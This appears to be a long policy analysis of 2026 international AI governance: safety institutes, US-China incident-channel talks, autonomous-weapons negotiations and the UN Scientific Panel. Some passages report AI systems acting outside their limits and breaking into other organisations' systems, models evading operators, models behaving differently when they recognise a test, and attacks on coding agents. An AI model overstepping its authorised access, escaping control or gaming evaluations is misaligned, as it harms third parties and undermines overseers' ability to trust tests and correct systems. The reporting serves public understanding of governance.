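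Critics' more basic complaint about Pax Silica is that it lacks a public roadmap. A government considering the partnership can read the declaration but would struggle to find out which kinds of access come first, what standard of protection is high enough or how much money it can expect. It has to commit politically before knowing what it will get in return, and the chip rule has shown that this can remain unsettled even after a country joins.

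Supporters can reply that the partnership was barely a year old in December 2026, and that governments do not normally publish plans for reducing their dependence on a rival, because the rival would read them. The Panama pilot also follows a stated plan to test in one country before expanding. These points are reasonable for minerals and shipping routes but weaker for access to AI, where a schedule of available computing time or training places would reveal little of use to China. WAICO has three broad priorities but no published timetable either.

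### Whether safety duties come with access

As far as is known, neither offer requires a partner to test models for dangerous capabilities, report incidents or limit what its developers build. A country can sign both founding texts without setting up a safety institute. Access and safety therefore remain separate in practice, even though both governments speak of them together.

The American offer imposes duties that mainly concern security. An export package has to include measures to protect its models and systems, and the buyer has to respect American export controls. Guarding a model's weights against theft has some safety benefit, because it reduces the risk that a criminal group obtains them, but it doesn't stop the model from giving dangerous help to an authorised user or behaving badly in Kiswahili. In the UN talks in July, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle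 breakthroughs, so it is unlikely to press safety rules on its customers.

China's offer includes safety among its aims but leaves the duties vague. In Shanghai, Xi promised that China would improve its domestic laws, technical standards and ethical guidelines so that AI stays "safe, reliable and controllable". A ministry in Cameroon that downloads a Chinese model still has to find out for itself whether the safeguards work in French, and no supplier is obliged to fix them if they don't.

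Safety duties could plausibly be added in two places. WAICO is supposed to harmonise technical standards, and its members could agree on tests that a model must pass before a government buys it. China would be the main supplier, so the rule would mostly affect Chinese companies, and trying to pass it would show whether the other members have real influence. On the American side, a platform that records the origin and route of advanced chips could one day help inspectors check compliance with an agreement on large training runs. The State Department designed the platform to speed up trade and keep technology out of the wrong hands, so using it for inspections would need a separate decision.

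Poorer buyers could also ask for safety terms. A group of African health ministries, for example, could refuse any diagnostic system, American or Chinese, unless it came with test results in local languages and a promise to report faults. Competition would then favour safety, because the first supplier to agree would win the contract. Buyers would need to negotiate together and know what to ask for, but at present governments mostly bargain alone.

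## How safety talks moved into small groups

After the summits turned to development, governments still worked on the dangers of frontier models, but mostly in a network of testing bodies, in the G7, and in talks between the United States and China. Most countries take part in none of these.

### Why safety work favours few participants

Testing a model for dangerous abilities produces dangerous information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, a safety institute's biologists ask it hard questions about laboratory work, often with the usual safeguards switched off, and note which answers would save an attacker time. This gives them a list of the model's most harmful answers, which no institute would share with all 193 UN member states.

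Commercial secrecy narrows the group further. In most countries, developers voluntarily give institutes early access to their models, and a company would probably stop if its test results reached a rival. Test questions also have to stay private. If they appear online, later models may learn the answers in training, which would make a good score unreliable.

The work is also expensive. In 2023 Britain gave an initial £100 million to the task force that became its institute, and most countries lack the specialists that such a sum would pay for. A delegation without testers can't contribute much to a discussion of how to score a test of hacking skills.

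Limits on AI development matter only if the states with frontier developers, chiefly the United States and China, accept them. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, University of Technology Sydney, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and both end up worse off. The United States fears that slowing down would let China catch up, and China fears falling further behind.

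These reasons apply strongly to raw test results and limits, but much less to warnings. A hospital in Ghana can protect itself from a flaw only if somebody tells it the flaw exists, and a notice to install a fix by Friday does not have to explain how the flaw works.

### The safety institutes' network

Ten governments and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit to work together on the science of AI safety. A network of safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and Latin America had none. China and India were not members, although both set up similar bodies early in 2025.

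China's absence matters most because the network can compare methods among American allies but gives American testers no regular way to compare results with their Chinese counterparts. The network would also be an awkward place to do so. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That September the center published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

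Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. In December 2025 the network also dropped "Safety" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay in. It also describes the work quite accurately, since members have mostly studied how to measure models.

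They have done this partly through joint tests. American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first in late 2024, running the same tests on an open-weight model from Meta. They tested academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, and found that small differences in set-up could change the scores. Singapore then led the ten-language test of safeguards, also on open-weight models. A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with other software. The testers examined leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks, and were again more interested in the method than in ranking the models.

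An agreement on limits would depend on institutes testing models consistently. If two institutes test the same model and get different results, a government accused of breaking a threshold can point to the more favorable one.

The network has no power over whether a model is released. Even if its members agree that a model is dangerous, they have to rely on the developer or its home government to act. Membership gives Kenya practice and contacts, but no right to see what Britain or the United States learns about an unreleased model.

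### A scientific report with wider authorship

The International AI Safety Report involves more countries. Governments asked for it at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio has led it from the start, and Britain's institute supplies the secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, and about 100 experts contributed to each. An advisory panel of government nominees reviews the drafts. For the first edition, the panel had nominees from 30 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and from the UN, the EU and the OECD.

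The International AI Safety Report summarises published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it may cause and how well safeguards work. It includes no new tests of models and makes no policy recommendations. A ministry with two technology officials can use it to get a reasonable picture of frontier risks without an institute of its own. The 2026 edition warned, for example, that models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them. That makes a good test result less reassuring, because a model may behave differently once in use.

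The International AI Safety Report depends on what companies and institutes choose to publish, so its broad authorship does not solve the problem of secrecy. That authorship does show that China and the United States could both contribute to a frank document about catastrophic risk, at least until the United States withheld its backing from the 2026 edition.

### The G7 keeps a framework its leaders do not mention

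The G7 began working on frontier models in 2023, under Japan's presidency, through the Hiroshima AI Process. That October its members agreed on a voluntary code of conduct, which lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release and reporting misuse. In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting framework. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

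Nobody checks the answers against a company's internal records, but the common questions make companies easier to compare than their separate safety frameworks do. One section of the questionnaire covers what the company does for wider human and global interests, so this safety instrument also addresses the cooperation agenda in a small way.

The G7 updated the reporting framework in 2026, but the texts its leaders issued at Évian that June did not mention it. They covered children's use of chatbots and AI-generated abuse images instead. The framework can continue without the leaders' attention because the OECD runs it day to day. But no president or prime minister has asked companies to complete its voluntary questionnaire, which may make them less willing to spend staff time on it.

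AI company executives sat at the table with the G7 leaders in Évian. There is a practical case for including them, because they control the models that governments want to make safer. But it also gave a few companies a hearing that most governments did not get. About 180 UN members were outside both the G7 and the group of five countries that joined its discussions, and they had to rely on the published texts.

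### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot acted outside the limits of their training or testing, and some broke into other organisations' systems. *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (Dylan Welch, German Marshall Fund, 2026) also lists an incident during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute.

Officials could no longer treat loss of control over AI as a forecast, because there were now victims. Companies in both frontier states had been involved, so neither government could blame the problem on the other's carelessness. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) notes that concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' September meeting.

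On September 23, the day before Trump and Xi met at the White House, the UN Security Council heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both described AI as a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting. He also said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

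The incidents were only one cause of this attention. Dario Amodei's essay had appeared earlier in the month, and Xi's state visit would have taken place anyway. The incidents also did not produce agreement on what to do. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the morning of the summit he posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning his Justice Department.

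### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, but they announced no agreement and did not hold a second round. The new attempt began in New York in September 2026, a few days before the summit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng were there for trade talks, and their teams also discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

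China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade consultations are a useful venue because Bessent and He are senior, meet regularly and can bring the results to their presidents. But tariffs and chip exports are on the same agenda, so a dispute over either could delay talks on dangerous models.

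The governments announced the summit's results on September 25 and 26. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both official texts, which are nearly identical. The table shows them alongside each side's public statements around the September and November meetings.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
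| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
| New limits, September | Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China agreed | Xi wanted AI "always under human control" |
| Outcome in Shenzhen, November | Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were required | Better communication and coordination, and AI "always under human control" |

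The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence." *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term. China's own text uses "AI" throughout the passage. The difference in names is mostly vanity, but if the governments cannot give the same account of what they agreed to call the technology, they could easily disagree later about what counts as an incident.

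Trump and Xi differed more in their public attitudes to new limits. Trump said they both wanted to leave things as they were, while Xi, standing next to him that day, spoke of a responsibility to manage AI for good. Xi gives up little by endorsing "human control," because the phrase commits no Chinese company to anything in particular. But it does leave room for a later rule, unlike Trump's "exactly where it is."

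The two governments plan to discuss AI's benefits as well as its risks, so the dialogue could in principle cover both agendas. But neither passage on AI mentions other countries, and nothing in the texts suggests that the governments are considering benefits for countries such as Togo or Paraguay.

### How an incident channel would have to work

The channel is the most practical part of the September agreement. Some commentators have compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was meant to keep an accident from starting a war. If a Chinese company's model broke into an American power company during a test, American officials might take it for an attack by the Chinese government. A quick message from Beijing, naming the model and explaining that its developer was shutting it down, could keep them from retaliating. Bessent gave much the same reason in a speech on November 10,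 saying he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

For that to work, the governments have to settle several things in advance:

1. They need a threshold for an incident serious enough to report. The United States first proposed covering incidents related to national security, which could mean almost anything or very little.
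2. Each side needs an office that receives reports from its own companies quickly, since a government can't pass on a warning it has not had.
3. Each needs named officials who can answer at any hour and understand what they are reading.
4. The governments need to agree on what a message contains and what the recipient may do with it.

The details of the U.S.-China alert channel are not public. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would trigger an alert or what the two sides would tell each other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

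Incentives may be harder to fix than staffing. Zhang and Du point out that a company or government that reports a failure makes everyone safer but bears the burden alone, and may reveal a weakness to attackers. If an American official tells Beijing that a frontier model has escaped its test environment, Beijing also learns how capable the model is. Officials will be tempted to wait until the other side finds out anyway. An agreed deadline for reporting would help, but neither government has announced one.

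### Whether the dialogue has met and the channel works

Both governments have acknowledged only one meeting of the dialogue, in New York in September. They planned the next exchange for November, and Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug amid friction over AI chips. The new American chip rule took effect the same day. The leaders also had trade, farm exports and Iran to discuss, so they can't have spent much of the hour on AI.

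China's official account of the meeting contains one line on AI. In an opinion column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that consequential safety talks "were supposed to take place" around the meeting and finds little to show for them. Trump gave no details of his "joint guardrails", though using the phrase was a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any. Bessent made one specific claim, which was about military AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

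The leaders talked about AI in November, but by early December neither government had published an account of a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or a list of guardrails. Both governments have agreed to set up the emergency channel, but neither has announced that it is working. It may exist in some form, since governments do not always publicize such arrangements. But an emergency channel works best if companies know when to use it, and there are no public instructions.

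The next chance is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the two presidents are expected to meet again. Their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027. If it lapses, the trade consultations where the dialogue takes place may become much less friendly.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argue in their commentary on the September summit, *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), that the US and Chinese governments need to keep meeting so that talking is a habit before something goes badly wrong. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) likewise valued the working groups more than any single result. This is plausible, although the 2024 Geneva talks show that one meeting isn't enough to establish regular contact.

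China may also have more to bring to an exchange than it did then. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, which found that only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. In recent weeks, though, Tencent published an 81-page report on a new model, including outside evaluations of frontier risks, and DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether one of its systems could escape human control. A Chinese government framework released in September also covers loss of control. Thorbecke expects more from researchers and companies sharing such work than from an accord between presidents. Such sharing could move faster than the official dialogue, but companies can stop whenever it becomes inconvenient.

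### What excluded states can fairly object to

The main objection to these small groups is that other countries bear risks they have no say over. This objection is strong after the summer of 2026. One of the incidents on the German Marshall Fund's list affected a German website, but Germany has no seat in the US-China dialogue. Zhang and Du warn that incidents can spread through third countries, shared software and supply chains. If Washington and Beijing decide which incidents deserve a warning, they will naturally think first of those that could cause a conflict between them, and might leave out others, such as a model shutting down hospitals in Jakarta.

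Excluded states also worry that a safety agreement between the frontier states would restrict everyone else. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the Security Council that steps taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as aimed at American chip controls, or at rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. At the same session, Clément Delangue, head of the AI platform Hugging Face, said that when OpenAI's models attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models blocked his team from using those models in its defence, so the team used an open Chinese model. Rules written only by the frontier states might well have removed that option.

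China also objects to small groups when doing so serves its interests. On November 16, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning was asked about a text on protecting technology that the United States had just signed with nine partners. She said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it. Three days later, Xi discussed AI guardrails bilaterally with Trump.

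Defenders of small groups reply that such groups move faster and can add members later. Their record on speed is mixed. The incident channel went from the New York talks to a joint announcement in about a week, which no UN negotiation could match. But more than two months later, the public still doesn't know whether anyone would answer a call. The safety institutes are a stronger example, since they ran three joint tests within about a year of forming their network.

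There is some evidence that an agreement among a few countries can gain wider support. About 50 countries and regions joined a "friends group" in 2024 to support the Hiroshima process, but the G7 governments and the EU had already written its code, so the new supporters gained little say over it. Amodei instead proposed to the Security Council that countries start with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and add verification and a global alert system later.

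Small groups make sense where secrecy or control of frontier companies matters. A country such as Paraguay does not need to see a model's answers about pathogens, and it could not enforce a limit on training runs in California or Hangzhou. But neither reason justifies withholding a warning from a country whose systems are at risk. The United States and China have so far not promised to alert affected states, though they could do so without giving those states a seat in their talks.

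## Why military AI is negotiated separately

Governments also negotiate military and civilian AI separately. Most agreements on civilian AI do not cover armed forces, so diplomats discuss drones that pick their own targets in one set of meetings, and chatbots and data centres in another.

### How civilian texts exclude the military

UN resolutions on AI usually exclude military uses in a few words. The US-led General Assembly resolution of March 2024 covers AI systems "in the non-military domain". The Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building and the 2025 resolution that set up the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue have the same limit. A Russian draft on AI governance that split an Assembly committee by 79 votes to 57 in November 2026 was also limited to "non-military uses of AI", according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

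European law makes similar exceptions. The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out national defence. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that sells one model to both hospitals and an army still has duties for the hospital version.

Governments give several reasons for negotiating military AI separately. One is secrecy, because a defence ministry that published a targeting system's test results would show its enemies when the system fails. Governments also point out that existing disarmament bodies have diplomats and military lawyers who know the subject. Russia has long argued that autonomous weapons belong in the expert talks in Geneva and that other forums duplicate those talks.

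The third reason is fear that a dispute over weapons would block agreement on other AI issues. The March 2024 resolution would probably have lost some of its many co-sponsors if it had included a paragraph on autonomous weapons, since some states regularly vote against the General Assembly's resolutions on that subject.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, is the oldest of the military forums. Each of its protocols restricts one kind of weapon, such as landmines or blinding lasers. Since 2014, its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks therefore do not cover most military AI, including software that sorts intelligence or recommends targets for an officer to approve.

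The legal dispute is about whether the existing laws of war are enough. Those laws already require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever the weapon. Russia and others conclude that no new treaty is needed. Supporters of a treaty reply that the laws assume a person makes these judgements. If a drone chooses its target an hour after launch, the commander who launched it may not have known who would be there.

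By September 4, 2026, the chair of an expert group had secured consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", according to a United Nations transcript. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reported that the text defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control over them. Campaigners complained that the text did too little about weapons designed to strike people directly, and that the United States, Russia and their allies had weakened it during the final week.

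The next step was the Convention's review conference, which began in Geneva on November 16. In August, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had called it "the clearest path available" to binding rules (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

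The Convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it weakened through the week. Løvold is openly critical of the result, but the changes are easy to see:

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
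| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. The conference therefore did not authorise treaty negotiations. It gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, with the decision on whether it will be binding left until the end, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*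 (2026).

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, called this "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The group's previous mandate gives the Swiss view a little support. Under that mandate, the experts were only to formulate "a set of elements" of an instrument, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), whereas they are now supposed to draft the instrument itself. However, Russia or the United States can still refuse the result in 2028, just as they could have refused a treaty.

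Most governments taking part wanted a stronger outcome. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST describes the 98 as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one, so firm support may be lower.

### The General Assembly's resolutions

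The General Assembly decides by majority, so neither Russia nor the United States can block a text on military AI. It has adopted two sets of resolutions on the subject.

The first set is about autonomous weapons. In 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution that asked the Convention's members to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported. On October 29, 2026, less than three weeks before the review conference, 163 voted for that year's text. The vote showed how isolated the opponents were, but it could not change the Convention's consensus requirement, which mattered more at the conference than the size of the majority.

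The second set covers military AI more broadly, including intelligence analysis, planning and logistics. The Netherlands and South Korea led the first resolution, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution in 2025 provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, a cautious choice that lets governments compare practices without committing them to negotiate.

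### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits cover all military uses of AI, and companies and researchers attend alongside governments. None of the texts from the summits is binding.

At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its list of principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

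The REAIM summits have lost support as their texts have become more specific, while the civilian AI summits gained signatories as their commitments became vaguer. The change of American administration also affected both series.

### What Trump and Xi are said to have agreed

On November 20, 2026, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a CNBC interview that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

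Bessent described the agreement in three ways in one interview, which AsiaOne published from a Reuters report. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A single drone that selects and attacks a truck on its own would violate the first version, but a commander could argue that the attack was too small to count under the other two.

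No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, as Voice of America reported that month in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's general position on human control of AI is consistent with Bessent's account but does not mention armed forces. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but without an agreed text, an American official who later accused China of breaking the promise would have no wording to cite.

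The two countries made more progress in November 2024, when President Joe Biden met Xi in Lima. In their written accounts of the meeting, both governments affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions in general, or only major ones |
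| What humans do | Keep "control" | Are "involved" |
| Written record | In both governments' accounts | None; Bessent described it in an interview |
| Binding or verifiable | No | No |

The Lima understanding was probably easy to accept, because neither government is known to have wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. It also leaves many risks unaddressed. If AI software wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president has six minutes to respond, a human still makes the decision but may have little basis for questioning the warning. The Shenzhen agreement would matter more, if it is real and precise, because armies already use AI in ordinary fighting and have a military reason to let it act faster than people can.

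Bessent gave his interview on the last scheduled day of the Geneva conference, while American diplomats there were resisting a mandate to negotiate binding rules. A government can favour human involvement and oppose a treaty that requires it without contradicting itself, but other governments can hardly rely on its promise if it won't put that promise in writing.

### The case for keeping military AI separate

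The Geneva conference is good evidence for negotiating military AI separately. Delegates spent most of a week debating whether to use the word "negotiate" or "elaborate". If the same diplomats had also been responsible for AI training in Paraguay or tests of chatbots in Swahili, the dispute could have stalled those projects, even though it had nothing to do with them. Majority voting would reduce this risk, but it would give military powers a reason to stay away.

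Military AI also relies partly on different technology. A drone can recognise a tank with a small image-recognition program that runs on a cheap chip. A rule for testing frontier models would not cover that program. The researchers who check whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen also know little about lawful targeting. Specialist weapons forums have worked before. In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely.

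### What the separation misses

The same frontier model can serve a hospital, a bank and an army. Suppose a safety institute finds that a new model is very good at breaking into power-grid software, and the developer adds safeguards to the public version. The developer could still supply a version without them to a military cyber unit. That version might be stolen or behave unpredictably, and cause power cuts for civilians. The UN's texts on civilian AI would not cover it, and neither would the autonomous weapons talks, because a hacking tool isn't a weapon that selects targets to kill.

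A company's terms of use are one of the few civilian safeguards that can apply to military customers, but the US government has acted to weaken them. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues. It also told the Defense Department to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. Officials can reasonably argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armies fight. But without an international rule, that leaves each government to supervise its own military use of AI.

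The exclusion also affects the cooperation agenda, because developing countries can be refused technology for military reasons that the main forum on sharing technology, the UN's Global Dialogue, is not supposed to discuss. The US government gave largely military reasons for the November chip rule, for example. Malaysia could raise the rule at the Dialogue, but the forum is poorly placed to examine those reasons.

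Speakers already raise military AI in civilian forums when it suits them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the Dialogue in July 2026. Nobody could negotiate the point there, but delegates from every country present heard it.

The case for separate negotiations is strongest for rules about weapons, which need military lawyers and depend on armed forces accepting them. It is weaker for frontier models that both civilians and soldiers use. For example, a defence ministry could tell a safety institute that a widely sold model had evaded its operators without revealing what the ministry was using it for.

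Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could also negotiate one outside the Convention, as governments did when they banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without the United States or Russia. Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will now have to do something similar. Such a treaty could set a standard and restrict the weapons its members buy, but it would not bind the two powers that blocked the mandate in Geneva.

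## How the United Nations put both agendas in one forum

UN members put safety and capacity-building for civilian AI into one process and kept military AI separate. They began with two General Assembly resolutions in 2024, and by July 2026 they had a scientific panel and a global conference that covered both safety and capacity-building.

### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States and its partners proposed the UN General Assembly's March resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Despite its title, much of it is about development. In the first paragraph, governments promise to bridge the AI divide, and in the second they stress that safety standards should "promote, not hinder" equitable access to AI's benefits. The fourth lists many kinds of help for developing countries, including training, computing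 resources and finance. Testing before release and incident reporting don't appear until the sixth, where the Assembly only encourages governments to promote them in line with their own priorities.

The draft had 55 sponsors, including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa but not China. The Assembly adopted it ten days later, and by then the United States had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

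The Chinese resolution, which the Assembly adopted that July with more than 140 co-sponsors, is mainly about capacity-building. China also used it to call for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, ABC News reported. Chinese diplomats could present this call as a criticism of American export controls, but it named no country and changed no rules, so American diplomats could accept it. The Americans had also pressed for the text to reaffirm safe AI and human rights.

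China had similar reasons to back the American text. The text leaves each government free to regulate as it chooses, and its long passage on aid matched what China was telling developing countries. It also protects American companies, because it calls for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", a standard UN phrase meaning that the owner must consent. Each power could therefore support the other's resolution while conceding almost nothing. For example, the United States did not offer chips in return for Chinese safety tests, and China did not ask for any.

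### From the Global Digital Compact to a panel and a dialogue

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on technology attached to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Compact covered both agendas. Members promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, but they only asked the Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways to finance capacity-building.

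Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on how the institutions would work, and the Assembly adopted the terms by consensus on August 26, 2025, in resolution 79/325. The negotiations were private, but the resolution's limits suggest what governments needed before they would all agree. It excludes military AI, provides no dedicated budget, bars the Panel from prescribing policy, and doesn't require governments to negotiate a joint text at the Dialogue.

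These limits probably helped several groups. Governments that feared UN regulation of their companies got a forum that cannot regulate. Developing countries got an equal seat and a standing place for capacity-building on the agenda, though no promise of computing power. Countries worried about frontier models got a regular scientific assessment, though nobody has to act on it.

The United States let the resolution pass but objected when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay also against, and an American diplomat called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, seemed to reply in Geneva that July, when she told anyone questioning the mandate that the answer was in the UN Charter, which commits members to cooperate on international economic and social problems. Her speech is in the UN's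 *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first day's main session.

### What the Scientific Panel reported

The Panel's 40 members were selected from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the UN (2026). Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The members divided into seven working groups and wrote their preliminary report in about six weeks. Everything in it needed consensus, and Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

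On safety, Bengio told delegates that there were still "no known technical guarantees" that AI would follow human instructions, norms or laws. Tanner and colleagues cite a finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. In some studies, attacks on coding agents already in use succeeded up to 84% of the time. Ressa described a frontier model that had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The ability to find such flaws can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them.

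The Panel's main finding on development is that access to AI does not guarantee benefits. Workers may finish some well-defined tasks faster, but a country's productivity will not necessarily rise unless its firms also have the data, skills and organisation to use AI. Language is another barrier, because AI works well in only a handful of the world's more than 7,000 languages. However, the Panel found that at least 1,000 others already have the foundations for it.

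One of Ressa's examples, machine translation of Tigrinya, belongs to both agendas. Between seven and nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak the language. Translations into or out of it have turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. More access to a system that makes such errors would make patients less safe, and a safety test in English would not find the problem. Fixing it requires Tigrinya speakers, data in the language and funding for both.

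### How independent the Panel is

The Panel made no policy recommendations. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise its evidence. Leaving them out also suits governments that agree on the facts but not on how to respond. For example, a finding that computing power is concentrated in two countries can lead one minister to call for a global fund and another for more open-weight models.

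Members found it harder to limit themselves to describing evidence when they spoke in the hall, though the positions they took were mild. Bengio said that the choice of policy belonged to the delegates, then gave his own opinion that the present path was "seriously dangerous". Another member called for rapid, coordinated international standards.

Two days after the presentation, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues published a critique in Tech Policy Press. They wrote in its title that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". Ressa had already given the Panel's general response to such doubts in her speech, saying that its members answer to no government or organisation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also stressed that they serve in a personal capacity.

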